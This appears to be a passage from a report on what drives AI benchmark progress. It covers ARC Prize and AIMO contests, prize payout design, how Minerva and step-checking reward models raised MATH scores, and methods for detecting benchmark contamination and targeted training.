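Those models had a separate public leaderboard, which allowed about $10,000 worth of computing power per entry instead of $10. The top score there during the contest was 53.6%, close to the best score in the contest itself. Then in December OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. The higher score passed the contest's goal of 85%, but o3 could not have won the prize.

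The 2025 contest used a harder version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. It drew 1,455 teams, almost the same number as the year before, and 15% fewer entries (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The top score was 24%.

The winners, two researchers at NVIDIA, received $25,000, a trivial sum for the company. NVIDIA publicised the result as "a breakthrough in scalable, economical AGI-style reasoning," and it probably valued the publicity for what its staff could do with a small model far more than the money.

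Systems outside the contest scored much higher. ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% as the highest verified score for a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. A company called Poetiq reached 54% by putting its own software around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at about $30 per puzzle. The contest winner cost 20 cents per puzzle but solved fewer than half as many puzzles as Poetiq's system.

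OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all published ARC-AGI scores for their models that year. The organisers see this as a success, and it shows that the benchmark had become important to companies. The prize money can't directly explain it, since closed models weren't eligible. The contest may have helped by keeping the benchmark in the news and paying for a hidden test and people to check the scores. OpenAI's o3 result is at least as likely a cause, because it gave the other laboratories a well-known score to beat.

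### Why scores jumped in 2026

ARC Prize announced its 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Across this contest and a parallel one on ARC-AGI-3, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries. Winners received nearly $1 million, including about $450,000 for Chen.

Another $700,000 for ARC-AGI-3 went unclaimed. Tufa Labs won that contest with a score of 72.56%, higher than the 62.7% ARC Prize had measured for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, though on different games.

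A larger prize doesn't explain the jump on ARC-AGI-2. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offered up to $700,000, about the same as the total for the 2024 contest. Entrants did have much better open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run offline. Several of them published papers that help to show how much difference this made:

| Entry | What it was built on | Score |
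|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's team (2025) | Small model trained on grid puzzles | 27.64% |
| Case and Danger | The 2025 winner plus a program without neural networks | 31.53% |
| Nguyen and Trinh | The 2025 winner's model with more training | 33.06% |
| Nguyen and Trinh | Qwen3.8-27B | 44.03% |
| Nguyen and Trinh | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 56.67% |
| Frieder | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 87.22% |

These scores come from the puzzles that the leaderboard used during the contest. The final ranking used a separate set, so the 2025 winner has 27.64% here and 24.03% in the official results.

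People who built on the 2025 winner made only small gains. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, gained about four points by adding a puzzle-solving program that uses little compute. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, gained a similar amount over the released model by training it on 1,920 real puzzles and scheduling its work better. They also generated 95,993 artificial puzzles, but no model they trained on these did better than the one trained on real puzzles alone.

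When the same two people switched to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, their best score rose by almost 24 points. Even the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, with no special preparation and no time limit, scored 42.4%. A contestant in 2026 could therefore download a model already far better than the previous year's winner.

A better model wasn't enough to win, though. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used the same model and hardware as Nguyen and Trinh and scored 30 points more. In Frieder's system, several agents separately write and test programs that might solve a puzzle, and another agent inspects their work and revises the answers. Frieder also trained the model on records of its own attempts and compressed it to fit the contest's machines. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices together.

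The model and the engineering can't be credited separately with 24 and 30 points, because Frieder's agents need a model that can write and debug programs. They would have achieved little with the 2025 winner's model, which only outputs grids. Faisal doesn't say which model Chen used, so it is unclear how much Chen's result depended on open-weight models. Some progress was made without open-weight models. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69%, while the best-known tiny model of 2025 scored about 8% on a public set of puzzles.

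Some of the effort went into coping with the contest's limits. Qwen3.8-27B reasons at great length, and in twelve hours on four modest graphics chips it had time for only one long attempt at each puzzle. Nguyen and Trinh raised its score from 26.81% to 44.03%, about what the unmodified model achieves with unlimited time. They capped the length of its reasoning, gave every puzzle a first attempt before any got a second, had the model write a program to check each answer against the examples, and trained it somewhat further. These techniques may be useful to people who want to run models cheaply, but a company with a large data centre could get the same score without most of them.

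### Olympiad gold without the prize money

The trading firm XTX Markets announced the $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize in November 2023. It set aside $5 million for the first publicly shared model to perform at gold-medal level in an approved competition, and the rest for progress prizes. The progress contests run on Kaggle, where entrants use open models on limited hardware and every answer is a whole number that a program can check. The non-profit Numina won the first contest in 2024 by solving 29 of 50 problems. A team from NVIDIA won the next in April 2025 by solving 34 of 50 harder problems.

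In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal result on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, though neither had competed for XTX's prize money. Each company's model solved five of the six problems, writing full proofs within the time limit for human contestants. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

To win the $5 million prize, the two companies would have had to share their models publicly. Even a company certain of winning would want to enter only if publishing cost it less than $5 million in lost advantage over its rivals. With a 50% chance of winning, the limit would be $2.5 million. Both companies were also already interested in the problem. DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level a year earlier, and each company could use better mathematical reasoning in its products and publicity.

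The prize seems to have had more effect on open models. Numina published about 860,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which other groups have since used for training. Someone else might have made a similar collection anyway, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had little reason to publish theirs.

The organisers of both prizes have good reasons for excluding closed models. Testing a closed model means sending the secret questions to its maker's servers, and after that nobody can be sure the questions are still secret. Offline contests also let a student compete on the same hardware as a large company, and everyone can learn from the winning entries.

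The record score in a prize contest can be very different from the state of the art. At the end of 2025, the best verified system outside the ARC-AGI-2 contest was 30 points ahead of the best contest entry. A forecaster who looked only at the Kaggle contest would have thought AI was much worse at these puzzles than it was. To predict contest scores, a forecaster needs to know how good open models will be by the deadline and how many capable people will work on getting them to run on the permitted hardware.

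### Whether contests make benchmarks popular

The organisers of ARC Prize believe their contest brought the benchmark a great deal of attention. Ott and colleagues' comparison of popular and neglected datasets does not support the idea that competitions generally attract attention. Only 10% of the popular datasets began as part of a competition, compared with 15% of the neglected ones.

With 20 datasets in each group, that is two popular datasets against three neglected ones. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 25 points in favour of the neglected datasets to 15 points in favour of the popular ones, so the comparison can't rule out a useful effect. It also concerns how a dataset was launched, so ARC-AGI, which Chollet published a year before the first contest, would have counted as a dataset without a competition. And many academic competitions offer little or no money, so they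 are weak evidence about the effect of a $600,000 prize.

The organisers' evidence is more relevant to large prizes, but they have an interest in the conclusion and cannot know what would have happened without the contest. The number of teams barely changed between 2024 and 2025, then rose almost sixfold in 2026, when there were two contests and a team could enter both. New AI programming tools had probably also made entries easier to produce.

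A benchmark can also get plenty of effort without a prize. The MATH record rose from 7% to about 95% in three and a half years without a contest comparable to those for ARC-AGI. Over much of the same period, contests worth $20,000 to $100,000 raised the ARC-AGI record from 20% to 33%. MATH was closer to what companies wanted their models to do, and it benefited much more from improvements in general language models.

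Prizes probably work best at attracting people with skill and spare time but no commercial reason to work on a problem. Thousands of them entered ARC Prize. Leading laboratories respond mainly to other incentives, and a prize of a few million dollars is unlikely to change their plans, especially if they have to publish their work to collect it.

### Paying for shared progress

Progress on a benchmark usually builds on other people's work, so it is hard to decide who deserves the prize money. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies contests in which every improvement becomes public at once and anyone can enter under any name. In its example, Carol raises a score from 0 to 4, and then Alice raises it to 14 in two steps of 5.

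If the best final score wins $1,000, a third person can copy Alice's program, improve it by 0.01 and take the whole prize. If the top two scores win $600 and $400 instead, Alice can submit her two steps under different names and collect both prizes, leaving Carol with nothing. Zanolini and Le applied the published prize rules of a real contest to the record of one of its tracks and found that one winner could have raised a $6,000 prize to $9,600 this way.

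Their solution is to pay for each improvement by its size. The sponsor fixes a price curve Φ in advance, and whoever raises the record from *a* to *b* receives Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*). Splitting the improvement at some point *m* gains nothing, because

[Φ(*m*) − Φ(*a*)] + [Φ(*b*) − Φ(*m*)] = Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*).

At $100 per unit, Alice receives $1,000, Carol $400 and the copier $1. Entering under extra names makes no difference. The sponsor can also limit the total cost by choosing a payment curve that rises by no more than the budget between the starting score and the highest possible score.

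If ARC Prize had spread its $600,000 evenly over the scores from 33% to 85% in 2024, each point would have been worth about $11,500. The published solutions, which reached 53.5%, would have earned about $237,000. Under the actual rules, they earned none of the $600,000. But an even spread would have left less money for the last 30 points, which might have been the hardest.

The formula for paying out a prize can greatly affect how much of the money goes to early improvements. Zanolini and Le looked at 91 successive records in a public challenge to train a small language model as fast as possible. If the sponsor had paid a fixed amount for each second saved, 85% of the money would have gone to the first ten records, compared with 43% if it had paid for percentage reductions in time.

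Random variation in scores is a more serious problem. When Nguyen and Trinh ran identical versions of one system on ARC-AGI-2, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. At $11,500 a point, a run one standard deviation above average would be worth over $22,000 extra, and an entrant could keep resubmitting the same program until it got one. Zanolini and Le suggest charging a fee for each submission and basing payment on fresh runs. The fee must at least equal the average gain from luck, which the sponsor can calculate only if it knows how noisy the scores are.

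Paying by size also fails to reward an idea that raises somebody else's score. MindsAI's early work on test-time training inspired other teams, including the ARChitects, who won in 2024, to develop their own versions. One way to measure such a contribution is to remove the earlier work and see how much of the later gain disappears. Zanolini and Le tried this on 24 pairs of mathematical proofs from one challenge, and every later proof failed without the earlier solver's part. This shows that the earlier work was necessary, but it gives no sensible way to divide the money.

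ARC Prize leaves some of these decisions to human judges. In 2025 it paid $50,000 for the best paper, twice as much as for the best score, and the winning paper described a tiny model that solved only 8% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In 2026 the $275,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-2 depended on the quality of a team's written explanation, which judges rated on six criteria. Judges can recognise a good idea that hasn't yet produced a high score, but entrants can't predict a judge's decision as easily as they can read a leaderboard.

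The rules also promised a $150,000 bonus to the first eligible solution to reach 85%, but Faisal reports that all four teams above that score shared it. Sharing avoids results like that of the Netflix Prize, where a team missed out on $1 million because it submitted 20 minutes after the winner. But it also makes finishing first less valuable, so entrants who expect to share a bonus may have less reason to hurry.

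Requiring winners to publish their code has helped later entrants. NVIDIA's team built its 2025 entry on the ARChitects' 2024 system. In 2026, Nguyen and Trinh reused NVIDIA's system, as did Case and Danger. Teams normally had to wait until a contest was over to use the winners' code. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize added two milestone prizes partway through the contest for the best open-source solutions, the first worth $37,500, so that other teams could use the leaders' methods before the deadline. A leading team has to decide whether its share of that money is worth helping its rivals compete for the much larger final prizes.

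## What targeted spending buys, and how to tell it from general progress

A laboratory targeting a benchmark can spend money on training data, a larger model or more computation for each answer. The two big jumps on MATH show roughly how much these raised scores in 2022 and 2023, because the teams published results with and without some of their methods.

### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, took three sizes of PaLM and trained each one further on mathematical text to make Minerva. They tested Minerva on MATH with one answer per problem, and again with a vote among many answers:

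| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The mathematical text made the biggest difference, adding almost 25 points to the largest model's score. The team collected 38.5 billion tokens of it from scientific papers and web pages with formulas. Programs that gather web text had often removed formulas, so the team wrote its own software to keep them intact. After this training, the smallest Minerva scored higher than the largest PaLM, which had 63 times as many parameters.

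The extra training took little compute compared with PaLM's original training. Steinhardt estimated that the mathematical dataset was 5% as large as PaLM's original training text, and the largest Minerva trained on only 26 billion tokens. For a model of a given size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the extra training used about 3% as much compute as the original. But the mathematical text raised scores much more because the general model was already good. The smallest model gained only half as many points as the largest from the same kind of data, even though it trained on six times as much of it.

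Google had aimed this work at technical reasoning in general, and some of the gain carried over to other tests. With one answer per question, the largest model's score rose from 7.1% to 17.6% on university science problems and from 58.7% to 63.9% on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. It rose only about two points on GSM8K, OpenAI's set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. Those problems need only basic arithmetic, so practice with formulas may not have helped much.

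The models were also given four worked solutions before each MATH problem, which encouraged them to reason step by step. The table doesn't show how much this helped, because PaLM's scores seem to include the same benefit. Steinhardt noted that step-by-step prompting had raised PaLM's score by about 40 points on GSM8K and by 5 to 25 points on other tasks.

About 12 of the 43 points that Minerva added to the record could have been gained with an existing model. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, an OpenAI model that was already public, and it scored 19.1% when the published record was still 6.9%. Anyone could have published a similar result by giving that model a good prompt. The record was low partly because few people had tried to raise it, so forecasters who took 6.9% as the limit of current models started from too low a number.

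Increasing the model's size from 62 to 540 billion parameters raised the score by about 7 points with voting and 6 without. The effect of size alone is probably larger, because the larger model was trained on only a quarter as much mathematical text.

Majority voting added almost 17 points. The largest model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the team submitted the most common final answer. This works because wrong attempts tend to be spread across many different answers. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 34% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. One attempt will usually fail, but the right answer will almost always win a vote of 64. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time, voting is less likely to succeed than a single attempt.

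When the 62-billion-parameter model wrote 256 solutions per problem, at least one had the right final answer for 84.5% of the problems, but voting selected that answer for only 43.4%. Some of the right answers were lucky guesses with bad reasoning. The team estimated that the model had found a properly reasoned solution to more than 68% of the problems, so a perfect method of choosing among the solutions could have added about 25 points without any improvement to the model.

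Memorised test questions probably explain little of Minerva's score. The team searched the mathematical web pages for the 100 problems on which the votes agreed most and found none of them. It also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems and saw no clear drop in accuracy. Those are small samples, but Minerva also scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam, where students had averaged 57% the year before.

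### How OpenAI improved on it

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) worked on choosing the right solution. They trained the base version of GPT-4 on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical material, then taught it to put each step of a solution on its own line. Human labellers marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral. The team used these labels to train a second model, a reward model, to predict whether a step was correct.

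If the reward model gives step *i* a probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> of being correct, the score of a solution with *n* steps is

score = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>.

GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the team submitted the one with the highest score. A solution's score is the product of the probabilities assigned to its steps. A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.98 at every step scores 0.82, but if one step falls to 0.3, the score drops to 0.25.

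This method solved 78.2% of the problems, 8.6 points more than majority voting among the same model's solutions. The team also trained a reward model only on whether the final answer was right, and that model did little better than voting. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports an advantage of about 8% for checking every step over checking only the answer, and notes that the data took a lot of labour.

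The labellers produced almost 1.1 million marks. If each mark took 20 seconds, which is only a guess, that would be about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person. To get more from each mark, the team mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly. In a simulation that used a large model in place of the human labellers, this selection was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

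Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training data to get more problems for the labellers, so the result did not count in Steinhardt's contest. They tested their models on the other 500, which researchers still use under the name MATH-500. The step-checking method also outscored majority voting, by 72.9% to 61.3%, on recent school exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too new to be in GPT-4's original training data.

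The result that did count was 69.6%, from majority voting alone. Steinhardt divided the improvement over Minerva like this:

| Source | Points |
|---|---|
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 4 |
| Larger model | 5 |
| More training text | 2 |
| Training on the model's own correct step-by-step solutions | 8 |
| Less mathematical text than Minerva | −1 |

These add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual rise of 19.3. By this account, 11 of the 18 points came from GPT-4 being a better general model and 7 from work on mathematics.

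The numbers are educated guesses, since OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training data. Steinhardt got the 4 points from research on DeepMind's Chinchilla, which suggested that a model with the right balance of size and data performs like a PaLM-style model four times larger. Making Minerva 8.7 times larger had raised its score by 7 points. If scores rise with the logarithm of size, making a model four times larger adds 7 × ln 4 / ln 8.7, or about 4.5 points.

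Steinhardt's estimate of 8 points is more doubtful. He based it on an analogy with another team, which had raised a model's score on GSM8K from 74% to 82% by training it on its own solutions. Lightman and colleagues included this kind of training only to get the format right and did not expect it to teach the model anything. If it helped less than Steinhardt thought, GPT-4's general ability accounts for even more of the result.

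Most of these techniques are now routine. Developers include plenty of mathematics in their training data, and reasoning models work step by step without being shown examples. According to Epoch AI, the change began with OpenAI's o1, which learned by attempting mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Having people mark every step has not become as central. Checking a final answer takes very little work, so a laboratory can do it for millions of attempts.

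### What another year of work was worth

In July 2022, Steinhardt estimated that a large organisation could gain 14 points (25th percentile), 21 points (median) or 28 points (80th percentile) by working on MATH for another year. These figures did not account for the chance that no organisation would try.

He reached these figures by listing improvements that looked available. A better method than majority voting could easily add 8 points, and perhaps as many as 25. More mathematical training might add 5, a better-trained version of PaLM 4, better prompting 3 to 5, and a larger model a couple more. He expected some but not all of these to happen.

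Steinhardt's estimate was good. The official gain of 19.3 points was slightly below his median. If the step-checking result had counted, the gain would have been 27.9 points, almost exactly his 80th percentile. This is only one case, and OpenAI was using a new general model that had cost far more than the work on mathematics. The estimate also can't be turned into a price per point, because Steinhardt did not assume a particular budget.

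The gain from the same work also depends on the model's starting score. A gain of 21 points from 50.3% removes 42% of the remaining errors. For a model that already scores 90%, removing 42% of the errors adds only about 4 points.

Some spending also stops raising scores once a laboratory has paid for a substitute. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained both PaLM and Minerva on MATH's own practice problems. PaLM improved significantly, but Minerva did not improve at all, presumably because it had already learned whatever the problems could add.

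### What laboratories buy now

Laboratories now spend heavily on reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic grading. An environment might contain a buggy program, the tools to edit and run it, and a hidden set of tests. The model tries to fix the bug many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever passed the tests. Someone has to design the task, make sure it is solvable and write a grader that the model can't easily fool.

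Laboratories build some environments themselves and buy others. Shafaq News names Mechanize and Prime Intellect among the start-ups in this market, and reports that two established firms, Mercor and Surge, are investing in it. Surge also sells experts' written work and feedback. Contrary Research reports that Surge can call on more than a million people and has contracts with most of the leading laboratories. Contrary Research belongs to an investment firm, and much of the information about this market comes from investors and vendors, who benefit if the market looks large.

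The best-known spending figure comes from a September 2025 report by The Information, cited by Epoch AI, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Shafaq News attributes the same figure to TechCrunch, but this is probably the same report repeated, not independent confirmation. That year ran until about September 2026, so this is the best figure for both 2025 and 2026, but it is weak because it describes a discussion at one company and doesn't show what the company went on to spend. It also covers environments of every kind, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the money went on skills that public benchmarks test.

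There is better evidence that this kind of training works. Epoch AI compared models that reason at length before answering with models that do not. On three of the four measures it examined, including an index of mathematics benchmarks, the reasoning models showed a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, also attribute the major gains of late 2025 to more computation for reinforcement learning, though they had predicted this themselves a few months earlier.

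It is often unclear whether an environment counts as targeted effort. A company that wants its model to use a computer's command line well will buy command-line tasks, which will also raise the model's score on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of such tasks. The developers may be thinking of customers, the benchmark or both.

Responsible developers at least check that their training data doesn't contain the test itself. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 questions and tasks from 12 groups of benchmarks, including MATH-500, GSM8K and three versions of Terminal-Bench, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check can find a copied question, but it isn't meant to catch a training set that drills the same narrow skill with new questions.

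Laboratories can also pay for more computation per answer, as Google did with Minerva's 64 votes per problem. With 5,000 problems and at most 512 tokens per solution, those votes required up to 164 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that is about $1,600, compared with $26 for one solution per problem, and any laboratory can afford it for a record score. A company that answers hundreds of millions of questions a day could not easily multiply its costs by 64, so a score obtained this way may depend on computation that customers will not get.

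### Writing a new version of the test

A model that has learned a benchmark's questions rather than the skill they test should do worse on new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to test how far models had overfitted to GSM8K.

A team at the data-labelling company Scale AI paid people to write GSM1k, a look-alike of GSM8K, without using language models. Other people then solved each problem independently, and the team discarded any problem where their answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team kept 1,205 of them, chosen so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

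The comparison only works if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. The team asked for problems with the same number of steps, then tested in several ways whether the difficulty matched. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

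Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's showed a consistent drop, while the leading models of the time showed almost none. Scores tended to drop further for models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. But even the affected models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

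Small drops don't mean much, because a model that scores 80% on 1,205 questions has a margin of error of more than two points from chance alone. Its GSM8K score has a margin of error too.

A more basic limitation is that a look-alike test can't detect practice on similar questions. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on a million new word problems in the style of GSM8K, but on none of the test questions. The model will do as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, because the practice helps equally with both. Matching scores therefore rule out reliance on memorised questions, but the laboratory may still have made a special effort to raise its score.

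Larger changes to the tasks can reveal some of this practice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results on MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are large, but some of the altered tasks may simply be harder. Having people try both sets of tasks, as was done for GSM1k, would help check this.

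In the same work, the team looked directly for leaked questions. They tested four Chinese base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after the answer. Sometimes a model wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The team counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote all of it, along with its answer, and none of it had been in the input.

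| Base model | HumanEval (programming) | OpenBookQA (elementary science) | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |

When the team marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. The drop shows that ERNIE had seen the leaked questions, but it exaggerates how much they raised its score. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions could still earn credit, so it had solved about 86% of the questions it did not recite. It may have memorised some of those as well, so 86% may also be too high. Measuring how good the model is would require new questions.

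The zeros for MATH-500 are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model can remember an answer without reciting the whole question unprompted. Wu and colleagues found that an older model from Alibaba could fill in the rest of more than half of the MATH-500 problems when given the beginning of each.

### Giving every model the same practice

A different approach is to train every model for the benchmark before testing it. If one model leads because it had more of this training, its lead should disappear once the others have had as much.

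Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried this with 56 base models of up to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, when developers had begun to mention adding test-like material to their training data. They then fitted the equation

*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*.

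Here *A* is the model's accuracy and *r* is the score from guessing. *C* is the computation used to train the model, and *c* is the point at which more computation starts to help. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same amount of training computation.

Newer models led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The team then trained all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. This improved the older models a great deal and the newer ones only a little, and the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant.

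The team also reproduced the lead artificially by training some of the older models on the practice material. Those models then outscored the other older ones by slightly more than the newer models had. Giving all the models further practice removed this lead too, which makes it hard to argue that the newer models had some other advantage that the practice happened to hide.

Leaked questions seem to be a smaller part of the explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead over older ones until the team rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Memorising the questions should have helped in either format, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice.

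The newer models may still have been better at mathematics, and the older ones may have caught up by learning it too. The experiment shows that the newer models owed their lead to training data rather than to more efficient learning in general. This is useful to a forecaster because a laboratory can buy such data whenever it wants. Where the ability came from may not matter to a customer who wants a model that is good at arithmetic.

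The method is also expensive, and it needs suitable practice material, which many benchmarks don't have. The choice of material can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained the same small model separately on 1,000 problems from each of several collections, and its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points.

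Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question to learn the format. It then answers each of the benchmark's other questions many times, and training rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer. It never sees the correct answers to those questions. When Wang and Heckel used a different starting question, the final score on MATH-500 changed by less than one point.

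They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several models that other teams had made by training it further. In the published results, the further-trained models scored an average of 27 points higher than the original on mathematics benchmarks. The difference almost vanished after every model was given practice. However, one model that had been trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead, so its extra training had probably taught it something new.

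Qwen is an awkward choice for this experiment because it had memorised much of MATH-500. Practice may have helped it recall answers it already knew, in which case the result is weak evidence about reasoning. Wang and Heckel saw a similar pattern with Meta's Llama models, so recall is less likely to be the full explanation, but a repeat on new problems would be more convincing.

The method can also show that a benchmark has had too little attention. Base models did badly at first at diagnosing a set of hospital cases, but after practising in this way they were about as accurate as human doctors. They had scored low largely because the task was unfamiliar, and a forecaster who treated those scores as a measure of their ability would have badly underestimated how quickly the scores could rise.

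### Looking for a common factor

Researchers can also look for targeted effort without training anything. If scores depend mostly on general progress, a model that does well on one benchmark should do well on the others, so an unusually high score on a single benchmark suggests that someone targeted that benchmark.

Models that score well on one benchmark mostly score well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A correlation of 0.73 means that one ranking accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.73² = 0.53). The rest could reflect specialisation, effort and noise.

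Epoch AI uses this pattern to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers that Google DeepMind funded, explains how the method links benchmarks through the models they have in common. A model of this kind gives each AI system *m* a capability *C*<sub>*m*</sub>, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*<sub>*b*</sub> and a slope *a*<sub>*b*</sub>. The expected score is

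1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)</sup>).

Suppose a system has a capability of 150, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. The expected score is 73%. If the system scores 83%, targeted effort could explain the extra 10 points, but so could a change of harness, which produced a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3.

Some of these differences form a pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the smallest number of factors that could explain the scores, and found one large factor and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second factor, named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, are good at long tasks with tools but worse at vision and mathematics. Anthropic may have put more effort into those long tasks, though the analysis can't separate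 a company's priorities from other differences in how it builds models.

The number of factors isn't settled. The *ADELE technical blog* says some earlier studies found one factor and others found three, and attributes the disagreement to the studies using different models and a narrow range of benchmarks.

A single large factor also doesn't prove that progress is general. If every laboratory buys practice tasks in mathematics and programming in the same year, scores on both will rise together. This will look like general capability in the analysis, even if the laboratories aimed every purchase at a benchmark. The method can detect a company that works unusually hard on one test, but not an industry-wide effort on all the popular tests at once.

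The correlations are probably too high as well. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A 2026 model will beat a 2023 model at both chess puzzles and tax questions, so the two tests will seem closely related even if they rank current models quite differently. Comparing only models from the same few months would avoid this, but there are far fewer, and many have never been run on the same tests.

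## How effort and the pace of progress affect each other

Early improvements on a benchmark tend to be larger than later ones. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, measured how quickly the improvements shrink. They first found a pattern in speedrunning, where people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, and then looked for it in AI. Their AI data, from Papers With Code, cover 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021.

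### Diminishing returns

Percentage points are an awkward unit for comparing improvements, because halving an error rate of 40% gains 20 points while halving one of 4% gains only 2. Erdil and Sevilla used log-odds instead. If *R* is the error rate, the log-odds of an error are *L*(*R*) = ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)). Their model is

ln[*L*(*R*<sub>*t*</sub>) − *L*(*R*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)] = *α* + *β* ln *t* + *ε*.

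Here *t* is the record's number, so *R*<sub>1</sub> is the error rate of the first published result and *R*<sub>4</sub> is that of the fourth record. The expression in square brackets is the gain from one record to the next. The size of a benchmark's first gain depends on *α*, which can differ between benchmarks. The slope *β* measures how quickly gains shrink as records accumulate, and *ε* is random variation.

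Erdil and Sevilla fitted this to 967 gains on the 254 benchmarks with enough records. The average *α* was −1.545 and *β* was −0.573. Suppose a benchmark's fourth record has an error rate of 20%. The typical next gain is *e*<sup>−1.545 − 0.573 × ln 4</sup>, or about 0.096. Subtracting that from −1.386, the log-odds of a 20% error rate, gives −1.482, which is an error rate of 18.5%. So the fifth record would typically raise accuracy from 80% to 81.5%. If the benchmark's first result had been the one with a 20% error rate, the next record would typically have reached 83.2% accuracy. Each doubling of *t* makes the typical gain about a third smaller.

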